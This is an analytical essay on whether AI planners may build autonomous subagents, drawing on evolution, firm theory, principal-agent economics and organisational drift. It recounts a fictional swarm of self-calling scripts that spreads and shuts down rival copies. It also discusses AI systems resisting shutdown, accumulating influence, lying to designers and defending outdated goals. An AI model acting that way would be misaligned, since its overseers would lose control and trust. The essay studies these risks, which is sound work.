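# Human organisations and evolution as analogies for agents built by AI plans

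## The argument that a good plan may build an agent, and the two precedents offered for it

The *subagent argument* is that an advanced AI system that only searches for plans can still be dangerous, because a good plan for a harmless goal may include building an autonomous agent. The *planner* is the system that searches for a way to reach a stated goal. A *plan-built agent*, or subagent, is an autonomous system built as a step in a plan. Some researchers have hoped to get the benefits of advanced AI from "tool" or "oracle" systems, which answer questions and pursue no goals in the world. If the subagent argument is right, an oracle's answer can lead to the kind of system its builders meant to avoid.

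Writers on the subject often cite two precedents. People set up firms, charities and government agencies to get things done, and some of these bodies outlive their founders and end up serving other purposes. Natural selection, which has no purposes, produced human beings, who pursue goals of their own. Both are real cases of something producing an agent, whereas much of the other support for the argument is abstract reasoning and invented examples. Their value as evidence depends on exactly what the argument claims.

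### The argument in steps

1. A person gives a planner a harmless goal, such as obtaining a large number of paperclips.
2. The planner searches over possible courses of action.
3. It ranks each plan by its result alone, that is, by how well the outcome matches the stated goal. A step that the person would hate costs a plan nothing unless the person wrote the objection into the goal.
4. An autonomous agent is often an effective means to a goal, because it can respond to events that the plan did not cover. Plans that include building one therefore tend to rank high.
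5. The agent need not share the planner's limits. A planner may lack memory, lack access to the outside world and fall idle once it has answered. An agent built to its plan can remember, act and carry on.

So a person who asks for something harmless and carries out the highest-ranked plan ends up with an agent that can affect things the planner never could. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and without the planner having any intentions at all.

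The argument depends mostly on step 4. A short forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, defends this step by arguing that a realistic plan has to stay within the money, energy and influence of the person who asked for it, and that the best plans use those resources most efficiently. But that person also controls an unusually effective resource, the AI itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better this plan is. A complicated plan might do this less directly, by creating an agent as a by-product, copying the AI's software into some other design, or leading people to consult the AI so often that its advice amounts to action.

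*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues for step 4 in a different way. Its example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and "consequentialism", by which he means a process that picks actions for their effects. He says such a process takes little information to specify but human values take a great deal, so most of the plans that acquire resources do it in ways that people would object to. This claim is about the list itself, before any agent has chosen a plan from it.

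The argument about resources requires only that the single best plan contain an agent, but it assumes that the planner includes itself among the available means. Wentworth's argument does not need that assumption. It relies instead on a count over the space of all plans, which nobody has carried out, and a real planner does not draw from that space at random, because it will find some plans much sooner than others.

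Step 5 led to an exchange in the comments on *Tools want to become agents*. One commenter argued that a tool told to do some finite task "and stop" would not create subagents, since an agent that carried on would break the instruction. The post's author replied that stopping one's current algorithm is different from making sure that one's hardware and software have little effect afterwards. A planner can suggest a plan and then stop, as told, while the plan sets up something that keeps running. The commenter still disagreed, noting that a mapping service asked for the way to one town does not give the route to another. Both can be right, depending on what "stop" applies to. If stopping is part of the goal by which the planner ranks its plans, a plan that creates an agent that never stops will rank badly. If "stop" only tells the program when to end its search, it does not limit what the search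 may find.

### A language model with no wants

The fullest worked example is fictional. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Veedrac (2022) addresses the reader as someone who has built a very capable language model (a system trained to predict text) and has considered the reasons to think it is safe. By this reasoning, the model has no wants, because training never gave it any use for them. It has no memory, and one pass through its network amounts to perhaps ten seconds of coherent human thought, too little to do much plotting. It draws on the same knowledge as everybody else. It has no more stake in the real world than in a fictional one, and it has no information about what day it is or who is typing.

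A user asks a language model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a shell script, a few lines of commands for a computer to execute. The script queries the model for a list of ideas, then queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code the model returns. Every query includes a note that it is part of a script for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow, and that the script can call the model any number of times.

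According to Veedrac, the model only has to produce the text that a helpful, well-informed assistant would produce, and such an assistant would know that language models can write simple programs. The model needs no hidden aim or picture of itself. It does not even have the right command for calling itself, so the script uses a plausible invented one. Yet the script is already a crude agent, with a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it.

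In the story, the user reads the script and doesn't run it. The post then describes what might have happened if the user had. The script could have crashed or placed many online orders. In the bad case, one of the many calls to the model returns a comment that the whole system is supposed to be a coordinated agent but is poorly coordinated. Other calls suggest fixes, such as telling later calls how much time remains, or rewriting the parent program so that it can inspect and change itself. Programs multiply across the user's computers until one branch, which has started to keep its results in a database, gains an advantage and shuts the others down. The underlying model is no smarter than before, but the group of programs around it now has memory and long-term plans, which the user's checklist had ruled out only for the model itself.

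Readers questioned how a few lines of script could lead this far. One asked why a model with no conception of itself would start reasoning about its role in an agent. Veedrac answered that the prompts accurately describe such an agent, and that continuing them competently requires working out what the agent would do next. Another reader asked how one program could shut down its siblings. The reply was that they all run with the same permissions, so an ordinary command would do. These answers explain how each step is possible, but they don't show how probable the whole sequence is, and a story could hardly do that.

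The user's last safeguard was not to run the code. In response, a commenter called Kronopath linked to a tool that already let people operate a computer terminal through GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Veedrac thought this was irrelevant, because GPT-3 was too weak to be dangerous in this way and because code is only the quickest of many ways text can affect the world.

### Where the precedents come in

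*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* follows the swarm with a comparison to evolution. Mammals evolved to care for their young, which helped their genes spread in the environment where they evolved. They did not evolve knowledge of genes or a wish to fill the universe with copies of them. Human intelligence then gave rise to societies that change too fast for evolution to control, and if people ever settle other stars, they will do it for human reasons. Similarly, training made the model good at ordinary texts, but nobody trained it to produce a self-improving web of programs.

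In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the training process, human beings to the model, and human societies to the swarm. Evolution is therefore a precedent for how the planner came about, and what people build is the precedent for the plan-built agent. Other writers make the comparison differently. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of "optimisation daemons", for example, evolution is the search and humans are the agents it produced.

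Veedrac later writes that humanity has layers of optimisation running "from evolution to individuals to companies to countries", and that none of them has goals that favour nuclear annihilation or engineered plagues. Nobody worked out the structure of DNA in order to end the human race. People came within reach of such catastrophes by pursuing many other goals hard. Veedrac uses companies and countries as examples of danger that nobody wanted, and does not suggest that they betrayed their founders or that corporations are already superintelligences.

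*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that starts from the economic puzzle of why firms exist inside markets, connects the two precedents more closely. It treats firms, markets and living things as nested levels of optimisation, with markets and evolution as the backstop. A market can bankrupt a firm and evolution can end an organism's line, but in the paperclip story no outside process constrains the swarm once it is running. If organisations behave tolerably because of the level above them, their good behaviour is poor evidence about how an agent without such a level would behave.

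### Whether agency and optimising power come apart

The commenter mesaoptimizer summarised the post as claiming that the danger comes from optimisation power and not from agency, and that "agency is orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that either can vary without the other. Veedrac accepted this as a reasonable takeaway. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated related questions with Yudkowsky, called the claim that the two are orthogonal clearly false on any reasonable definition of the terms. He wrote that it only seemed to make sense at a level of abstraction too high to be useful.

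Ngo's main reason was that people have to think while they carry out a plan as well as while they draw it up. He thought it misleading to picture all the planning as done in advance, with agency coming in only at the execution. That picture resembles the claim that a single line of code separates an oracle from an agent, which he granted for systems of unlimited power but thought confusing for realistic ones. If he is right, the subagent argument has a problem with its starting point, a planner that looks harmless. A system that cannot revise its course as events unfold would also be poor at long and difficult plans, so the planner would be either too weak to produce a dangerous plan or already much of the way to being an agent.

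Veedrac answered that the story contains no finished plan. The programs query the model about what to do, run the answer and query it again, so the thinking happens during execution, as Ngo says it must. On this account, optimising power is the ability to produce good next outputs given what has happened so far, and agency means enacting those outputs or wanting them enacted. The two can occur separately, as with a nuclear weapon, which is highly optimised but not an agent, and a dog, which is an agent but no great threat. Ngo conceded that he had not read the post very carefully and might have misunderstood it, and apologised for seeming to doubt Veedrac's motives, but he stood by his worry about the general position.

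The reply seems adequate as a defence of the story but less so as a defence of the slogan. Step 4 of the argument depends on agents making plans work better, since otherwise a search over plans would not favour those that build agents. *Agents are dangerous*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, explains how agency helps: agents can give themselves more optimising power, and an agent that searches in a general-purpose way can apply that search to anything its model of the world covers. The subagent argument needs only the more modest claim that a system can be good at finding plans before it has any disposition to act on them. Ngo's objection makes that claim harder to accept for long plans but does not refute it for short ones, and the paperclip story only requires the model to find short plans.

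Ngo raised a separate difficulty under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He suggested taking the passage about plans for curing cancer and substituting other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, or taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure each time, but it plainly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without recruiting anybody. The argument must therefore depend on some feature of the task that it leaves out. One respondent proposed that danger rises with difficulty and with entanglement in the real world, which would make chess safe and the company unsafe. Ngo asked why the line should fall there rather than at tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky. He agreed that more agentic systems would do these tasks better,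 but doubted that a system must be highly agentic to do them very well.

The paperclip story partly supports him. The model's first answer, to buy paperclips online, is a good plan with no agent in it. The model produced the script only when the user pressed for something better. Whether a planner's output includes an agent may therefore depend on how hard someone pushes for improvement, a factor the five steps leave out.

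### Four claims that an analogy may support separately

The subagent argument, as people usually present it, bundles four claims:

- **Creation:** planners build agents, or produce plans by which other people build them.
- **Persistence:** the agents outlast the task.
- **Drift:** their goals change.
- **Harm:** the result is seriously bad.

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. A consortium that forms to build a bridge and dissolves when the bridge opens is evidence for creation but against persistence. A charity that continues after the disease it fought has disappeared is evidence for persistence, and if it takes up a new cause, it is evidence for drift as well. But it may do excellent work for the new cause, so anyone who cites it as a warning needs separate evidence of harm.

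An agent can also do harm without lasting long or changing its aims. The user in the story wanted paperclips by tomorrow, and a fast enough swarm could do its damage well before then. Its goal remains making paperclips throughout. A precedent in which agents last for decades and slowly change their aims would therefore describe a different kind of disaster.

### Drift and literal pursuit

*Drift* is a change over time away from the goal that an agent or organisation was created to serve. *Literal pursuit* is the opposite failure, in which the agent keeps to the stated goal and damages whatever the statement left out. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* gave an example. A machine has one module for type A problems and another for type B problems. Its owner, who has only a type A problem today, asks for the cheapest possible solution. The machine sells the type B module on eBay to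 reduce the total cost. This meets the request but leaves the owner without the module if a type B problem comes up tomorrow.

People usually cite organisations as examples of drift, such as an agency that comes to serve its own staff or a party that forgets its programme. The subagent argument, however, is mostly about agents that pursue their goals literally. Veedrac's swarm optimises for paperclips from beginning to end, and the winning branch keeps records of the programs it shuts down so that it can check later that it is preserving their intent. Wentworth's worry about cancer cures is of the same kind, since the plans he fears do cure cancer. A long list of organisations that drifted from their founders' purposes would therefore do little to support or weaken the argument's central fear.

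Drift might even reduce the harm from a badly stated goal. The obvious protection against drift is to make an agent follow its stated goal more strictly, but if the goal is badly stated, this makes literal pursuit worse. If an organisation's managers quietly set aside a clause in its charter because following it would hurt people, the organisation has drifted, but it has also avoided the failure that the paperclip story describes.

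David Udell, commenting on Veedrac's post, pointed to a third possibility. An incoherent optimiser may happen upon a more coherent one, and the new system need not inherit the goals of the old, which may have been too incoherent to have any. The agent then has the wrong goal from the outset, rather than drifting away from the right one or pursuing the goal it was given too faithfully. Evolution fits this case better than drift, because human beings did not start out aiming to spread their genes and later give it up.

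### What a precedent has to share with an AI planner

An analogy is evidence when the two cases share the feature that produces the outcome. If faulty wiring burns down a white house, the fire is evidence of danger to other houses with the same wiring, but not to other white houses. In the subagent argument, the feature that the cases need to share differs from claim to claim.

A precedent for a plan that builds an agent needs a maker that compares different ways of reaching a goal and chooses to build an agent because of the result it expects. If the maker had no other option, its choice is not evidence of what good plans tend to contain.

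For persistence and drift, the comparison depends on what keeps the agent going or changes its aims, and whether an AI agent would have anything similar. If a government office survives because its employees need their salaries, we can't infer anything about software, which isn't paid. But the office might instead survive because closing it would take someone a lot of effort, while leaving it open has no downside for them. The same could be true of a forgotten program on a server.

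A precedent used to judge the harm a plan-built agent might do should have similar reach and face similar checks. Courts, competitors and mortality limit what an organisation or a person can do, and a plan-built agent might face fewer or different limits.

All four claims also have a selection problem. Writers are more likely to cite an organisation that strayed from its purpose than one that did its job and closed, because it makes a better story and leaves more behind to cite. A few striking cases therefore cannot show how often any of this happens.

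Human founders meet the test for creation fairly well. They look ahead, compare an organisation with other means and choose it because they expect it to work. But they also reject plans for reasons nobody wrote down, which the planner in step 3 does not do, and they have ambitions of their own. Natural selection fits step 3 much better, since it favours whatever leaves more descendants, regardless of anything else. Its weakness as a precedent is that it does not look ahead. It did not plan human beings as a means to anything, and it acted only on organisms that already existed. The subagent argument is about a planner that looks ahead as founders do and, like natural selection, disregards everything outside its criterion, and neither precedent has both features.

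## Economic models of why people found firms and what delegation costs them

Economists have studied since the 1930s why founders choose an organisation over other ways of reaching their goal. They have also modelled what people lose when they delegate work, and these models became the subject of a dispute about AI in 2019.

### Hiring compared with buying

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why people set up firms if prices can coordinate production without them. Economists of his time described an economy with nobody in charge, in which steel moves to the use where it is worth more because its price rises there. But inside a firm, a workman moves from one department to another because somebody orders him to.

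Coase argued that people found firms because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each transaction. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits in return for pay. This helps most with services needed over a long period, because the buyer cannot forecast what he will want done. The supplier may not care which of several jobs he does, but the buyer does, so they leave the details for the buyer to decide later. Coase thought firms would be unlikely to emerge without uncertainty.

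Coase also rejected some rival explanations. If people set up firms because they enjoy giving orders, they would pay for the privilege, but most bosses are paid. The economist Frank Knight had argued that firms arise because those with good judgement take charge and guarantee wages to everyone else. Coase replied that people can sell good judgement as advice, and that contractors often work for a guaranteed sum without anyone directing them.

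The same reasoning explains why the whole economy is not one big firm. As an entrepreneur takes on more transactions, each one costs more to organise and he makes more mistakes about where to put his resources. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. A sales tax would therefore make firms larger, since it applies to purchases but not to the same work done in-house. The telephone could make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether it cut the cost of managing more than the cost of buying.

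This is good evidence for creation, and the motive is close to step 4 of the subagent argument, in which an agent is useful because it can respond to events the plan did not cover. But Coase's founder hires only when hiring is cheaper than buying, so if he wanted paperclips, he would often buy them instead of hiring people to make them. His employees are also less independent than a plan-built agent would be, because he stays and decides the details as they come up. A planner that falls idle after giving its answer leaves those details to the agent.

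### Who decides the cases that no contract covers

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of what happens when a contract leaves something open. *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Hart's Nobel prize, gives several reasons why contracts are incomplete. The parties may be unable to measure performance or describe it in advance, and a judge may be unable to verify it afterwards. In Grossman and Hart's 1986 model, the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open about its use, and may use it in any way that no contract, custom or law forbids.

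Ownership then affects how hard people work. Suppose an agent can put effort *a* into learning to make a product. The product is worth 8*a* to the principal (the person he makes it for) and 4*a* to the next-best buyer, and the effort costs him *a*²/2. Their joint gain reaches its maximum of 32 when *a* is 8. No contract can refer to his effort or to the product's value, and production requires a machine.

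- If the principal owns the machine, he can produce nothing without her consent, so they bargain and split the value equally. He receives 4*a*, chooses an effort of 4, and the joint gain is 24.
- If he owns the machine, he could sell elsewhere for 4*a*. He gets that amount plus half of the remaining value, 6*a* in all. He chooses an effort of 6, and the joint gain is 30.

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' simplified version of the Grossman–Hart model. The principal's share falls from 16 to 12 when the agent owns the machine, so she would want more than 4 for it. The agent would pay up to 10, so both can gain from the sale. Hart and Moore extended the theory in 1990 to many people and many assets. Transferring an asset strengthens the new owner's incentive to invest and weakens the old owner's, so ownership should go to whoever makes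 the most important investment that no contract can cover.

This gives a founder a reason to create an agent with real independence, which Coase's theory did not. It also bears on whether the agent persists, because the owner of a machine still has it when the job is finished. But the reason holds only if the agent works harder when it expects to keep more of the result, and software may not. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, warns that financial rewards might not change how an AI agent pursues its goals. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how far an agent's behaviour responds to its contract, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. If an AI agent's behaviour does not respond, the planner gains nothing by giving it ownership and needs another reason to make it independent, such as speed or the planner's inability to stay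 and supervise.

### Agency rent, worked through once

An *agency rent* is the extra pay an agent gets, beyond its cost of doing the work, because the principal cannot fully observe that work. Suppose a founder hires a manager for a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Effort costs the manager 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Both are risk-neutral, and the manager's pay cannot be negative.

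If the founder could see the effort itself, she would pay 10 for it. The project would bring in 80 on average, and she would net 70.

Now suppose the founder sees only whether the project succeeds, so she offers a bonus for success. The manager expects 0.8 times the bonus, minus 10, if he makes the effort, and 0.4 times the bonus if he doesn't. He will make the effort only if the bonus is at least 25. With a bonus of 25, his expected pay is 20, which is 10 more than he needs to compensate him for the effort. That extra 10 is the rent, and the founder nets 60.

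In many jobs even success is hard to establish. Suppose she sees only a signal, such as an auditor's report, that has a 0.7 chance of being good if the manager makes an effort and a 0.5 chance if he does not. The bonus must now be 50, because effort raises his chance of getting it by only 0.2.

| What the founder can reward | Bonus | Expected pay | Manager's rent | Founder's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
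| Effort itself | none (flat fee of 10) | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Success | 25 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| The signal | 50 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Nothing, and she accepts no effort | none | 0 | 0 | 40 |

In general, the rent equals the cost of effort times the chance of a bonus without effort, divided by the amount that effort adds to that chance. It grows as the signal becomes less informative, until the founder does better by not paying for effort. For example, if effort raised the chance of a good signal only from 0.5 to 0.65, she would net about 37 by paying for effort, less than the 40 she gets by not paying for it. Because she can always take the 40, delegation costs her at most 30 of the 70 she would get under perfect observation.

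The rent in this example depends on the rule that pay cannot be negative. If the manager could pay 10 up front for the chance of the success bonus, he would break even and the founder would net 70 again. A franchise contract goes further by having the agent pay a fixed fee and keep whatever the project earns. This gives him full incentive to choose the right level of effort, but he needs enough money for the fee and must be willing to bear the risk. *Providing Certainty* (2026) notes that in the standard models, which follow Bengt Holmström's 1979 work, an agent without a floor on pay gets no rent, but its own model produces rents without one.

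### Loss down a chain of command

Oliver Williamson, who built on Coase's work, modelled a loss that would occur even if everyone in the organisation wanted what the founder wanted. In his 1967 model, each subordinate carries out only a fraction of what the superior intended. If each layer passes on 90% of the intent, two layers pass on 81% and five pass on about 59%. Information also degrades at each layer on its way up the hierarchy, so the people at the top give orders based on a distorted picture.

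Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one, a drawing of an owl was copied by eighteen people, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson used this kind of distortion to explain why firms do not grow without limit. If every manager supervises ten people, an extra layer multiplies the workforce by ten but the useful work by only nine, and the firm also has to pay the additional managers. Eventually another layer costs more than it brings in.

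The result assumes that losses add up and nobody corrects them. Calvo and a co-author showed that the result also depends heavily on how supervision works. The height of the hierarchy may limit the firm's size if employees can tell when someone is checking on them, but not if they can't. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels and explore three remedies: mentoring, a second hierarchy parallel to the first, and stronger ties between each superior and subordinate.

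Control loss is relevant to drift, although it happens between layers rather than over time. If each layer passed on 90% of the founder's intent, an organisation with five layers would lose 41% of it on its first day. Control loss could also matter for AI agents that hand work to other agents, an issue that *Governing AI Agents* raises. But the 90% is illustrative rather than measured, and intent is not always lost gradually. If someone passes on the instruction "buy paperclips, but spend no more than £50" without the spending limit, the result may be much worse than achieving half of what the founder wanted.

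### Hanson's case that the losses are modest

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two ways AI could lead to disaster without a sudden takeover by one malicious system. In one, AI makes it much easier to pursue measurable goals, such as profit or few complaints to the police, and society gradually loses the ability to pursue anything else. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well until they are entrenched. Then an automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system starts defending itself against shutdown.

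The economist Robin Hanson read this as a claim about agency. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argued that agents' rents and principals' losses probably grow roughly in proportion to the work done, so people who get twice as much from their agents also lose about twice as much compared with a perfect arrangement. On his reading, Christiano's claim requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than if they had never used AI. Hanson knew of no support for that in a very large literature.

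Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden information, noisy results, impatience, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. Hanson pointed out that greater intelligence in agents is not one of them. In most models, agents already reason perfectly, and the result is typically "limited and modest agency rents and failures". He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable managers, and he suspected the child would do better.

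The worked example fits his description. The manager reasons perfectly, and the founder is never worse off than she would be without the manager's effort. But perfect reasoning achieves little, because the manager has only two options, the founder knows both, and there are no others to discover.

Stuart Armstrong, also an AI safety researcher, answered with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). The protector of Edward V of England deposed him, became Richard III, and probably killed him. The Empress Dowager Cixi, regent to the Guangxu Emperor of China, put him under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study settings in which strong institutions punish serious betrayal. Hanson's conclusion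 holds for AI only if institutions or rivals can restrain AI agents in the same way, and Armstrong did not think anyone could count on that.

A commenter objected that these cases suffer from selection bias. Adult rulers also lose their thrones to advisers, so one should compare how often this happens to child and adult rulers. If the rates are the same, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may matter little. Nobody in the exchange had the figures. Armstrong replied that he had used child rulers because Hanson had, and that he mainly wanted to show a kind of agency failure that economists rarely list. His cases are relevant to how much harm an agent can do, because they show that a principal can lose everything, but they don't show how often this happens or that the advisers' intelligence was the cause.

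### What Carlier and Davidson found

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and consulted several contract theorists. They found only two such models. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could model such a principal, but the questions they usually study don't require one. When one side is less rational, it is usually the agent, as in models of firms that exploit customers' mistakes. A reader pointed out that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched, which is a real gap because their conclusion depends heavily on the absence of other papers. Even so, the literature Hanson cites seems to contain very little on the disputed case.

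They identified a larger obstacle in the scenario where an AI does something catastrophic that its designers never thought of. Nearly all models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist, told them it is easy to write a model without this assumption. If a principal rewards lower carbon dioxide levels and does not know of a chemical reaction that would achieve them while killing everyone, she may end up paying the agent to cause that reaction. He suggested that economists give this case little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately.

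Suppose the founder pays the manager a bonus of 50 for a good signal, and he discovers a trick that costs him 5, produces a good signal nine times in ten, and destroys property of hers worth 1,000. Honest effort earns him 25 on average and the trick earns him 40, so he uses the trick. Her losses are no longer limited to 30, because that limit depended on idleness being the worst thing he could do. The model cannot show whether such a trick exists or whether she would have foreseen it, which are the points people disagree about in the case of AI.

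Carlier and Davidson found Armstrong's point about enforcement less convincing. They argued that if people could not enforce agreements with AI systems, people would soon notice and stop using the systems. Commenters doubted this, because it holds only if the first failures are small enough to learn from, and because people might knowingly accept minor losses from an unenforceable arrangement when the benefits were larger. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing literature provides little evidence for or against either scenario, partly because its results depend so much on the details of each model.

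### Christiano's answer on rents

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents, he said no, because ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively richer. People would also be richer in absolute terms, much as Americans gain when China grows richer, but their share of influence over the future would shrink, and a later conflict could leave them worse off. The main harm would happen after the delegated work was done. A principal-agent model can be used to work out how much an agent earns, but it doesn't cover what the agent later does with the money, such as buying a gun and shooting his employer.

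In the example with the noisy signal, the founder nets 45, more than the 40 she would have without the manager's effort. The manager's rent is 25, more than a third of their joint gain of 70. If AI agents across an economy saved such rents and acted together, they could gain a great deal of influence even though each founder was right to keep delegating. Christiano's reply therefore removes the conflict with Hanson's literature, but it depends on agents that persist and accumulate rents. Carlier and Davidson noted that it would be hard for a system switched off after each task to carry rents forward.

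The argument also depends on these rents existing. The commenter Wei Dai asked why competition between agents would not remove them. In the example where the founder can reward success, a rival might offer to work for a bonus of 20 instead of 25. Once hired, he would earn 6 with effort and 8 without, so he would make no effort, and the founder should turn him down. Underbidding fails unless the rival can pay something up front, finds effort less burdensome or is easier to monitor. AI agents might well be easier to monitor or cheaper to run than people, and because they are easy to copy, competition among them could be intense. Nobody in the exchange had estimated how large AI rents would be, and Carlier and Davidson thought new models could help.

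### The reward function as an incomplete contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compared an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, with a contract that cannot cover every case. Designers leave things out for many of the same reasons as people who write contracts. They cannot think of everything, covering more cases takes effort, and current methods cannot specify some of what they want. They may also plan to revise the reward later.

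Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward covers only boxes. A human worker with an equally narrow contract would walk round the vase, because law and custom fill the gap in her contract. She might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. They conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need something similar. They doubt that designers can program in a community's norms, which vary too much with context. If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, for example, breaking the vase might be right. They propose building systems that can predict what the people around them would condemn and count that against an action.

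The robot is an example of literal pursuit, not drift, since it does exactly what its reward function specifies. One of Carlier and Davidson's commenters argued that people will mostly delegate to AI by setting its motivations, so the "contract" is the AI's own motivation and needs no court to enforce it. If so, the problem is what the contract omits, and stronger enforcement would not help.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economics to argue that when only part of a job is measurable, a weaker incentive on that part can be better, because a strong one pulls effort away from everything else. And when two parties renegotiate, the old contract sets the terms on which they bargain. A sufficiently strategic AI might therefore have to be "bought out" of its original reward when its designers found a better one. This raises a concern about persistence as well as harm, since the agent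 would have a reason to defend an outdated goal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) includes their approach, incomplete contracting, among the economic frameworks behind current alignment work.

### Recent models with a weaker principal

Since 2025, economists and computer scientists have begun to fill part of the gap that Carlier and Davidson found. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), a human designer must decide whether to give a treatment, but only an AI knows the true probabilities. The AI reports a set of probabilities, and the designer makes the decision that would be best if the report were correct. The designer cannot tell whether the AI wants to help or hurt them. A hostile AI can lie, but only in ways that would not reveal its hostility. The aim is to find out how much information and discretion to give the AI so that the possible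 damage stays bounded.

The designer in this model knows less than the AI but still reasons perfectly, and the only decision is whether to treat. A hostile AI can mislead the designer but cannot surprise them with an action they had not considered. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also drops the usual assumption that the principal knows the agent's bias. In this framework, delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds can be rational even when the AI is moderately misaligned. This result favours founders giving any agent they create a narrow remit.

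Other recent models leave the gap open or reverse it. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal understands the world correctly and the agent is mistaken. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) studies how market prices affect an AI delegate's incentive to divert computing capacity to its own ends. It also cites a 2025 model by Ely and Szentes in which AI is self-propagating software subject to natural selection, making persistence central.

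*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives an example of a similar floor for an AI assistant. The assistant expects a dissatisfied user to stop using it, and nothing worse can happen to it. A very disruptive answer could harm the user far more than losing the service would, but a heavier penalty for such answers has no effect because the assistant's losses stop when the user leaves. The floor on pay in the founder's example only made good work more expensive, while the floor here also weakens the deterrent against serious harm.

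*Incentive-Responsive Agents* finds that existing contract models for AI cover a single task or service, and proposes one for repeated interactions over weeks, in which the agent's memory, reputation and length of service are part of the contract. An agent that expects to continue has more to lose from bad behaviour, so its designers can use continued existence as an incentive. This also gives the agent an interest in continuing to exist beyond any particular task.

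## Case histories of parties, agencies and charities whose goals changed

Human organisations often acquire an interest in outlasting their original task, and sociologists have studied this since before the First World War. One common result is *goal displacement*, in which another goal, often the organisation's own survival, replaces its official purpose. The classic studies cover a socialist party, government offices, a regional development agency and a polio charity. They all begin after the organisation was founded, so they are better evidence of how organisations persist and drift than of how they are created. Whether the change did harm varies by case.

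### A democratic party run by its officials

The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907 and published his book on political parties in 1911. The party was the largest and richest socialist party in the world. It wanted to bring a democratic revolution to the German state, and it claimed to run itself democratically in the meantime. Its members therefore had more reason than most to resist control by a few leaders, which made the party a demanding test of whether organisations fall under such control.

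Michels's explanation starts with size. Ten thousand members cannot meet to debate every question, so they choose delegates. *Oligarchy*, an extract from the book, describes how hard some early groups tried to control their delegates. Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect the chief of their league, and he could not negotiate with employers until every member had signed a written authority. Some English unions picked delegates by lot. These methods fell out of use as the work grew more complicated and required specialist knowledge and skill in public speaking. Parties then started to train their own officials. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counted in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual work.

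Members then find their leaders hard to replace, because everyone else has a job to do and doesn't know how the party works. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after falling out with ordinary members over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three. In parts of Germany, leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress. Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and called this the *iron law of oligarchy*.

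The iron law is about who controls an organisation. A small group could control a party and still pursue what its founders wanted, so the law alone does not explain why a party's goals change. Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* gives the rest of the explanation. Paid officials depend on the party for their living and no longer live like the workers they represent. They come to put the party's survival first, until it becomes what Michels called "an end-in-itself". Michels later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, although their ideology suggested they should. He thought they gave way because their existence depended on the national framework. He believed the leaders meant well and were not corrupt.

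Tolbert and Hiatt's *On Organizations and Oligarchies* quotes Michels's remark that losing their posts would be "a financial disaster" for the officials he described. It compares these officials to managers of large companies, who are supposed to represent shareholders but have interests of their own.

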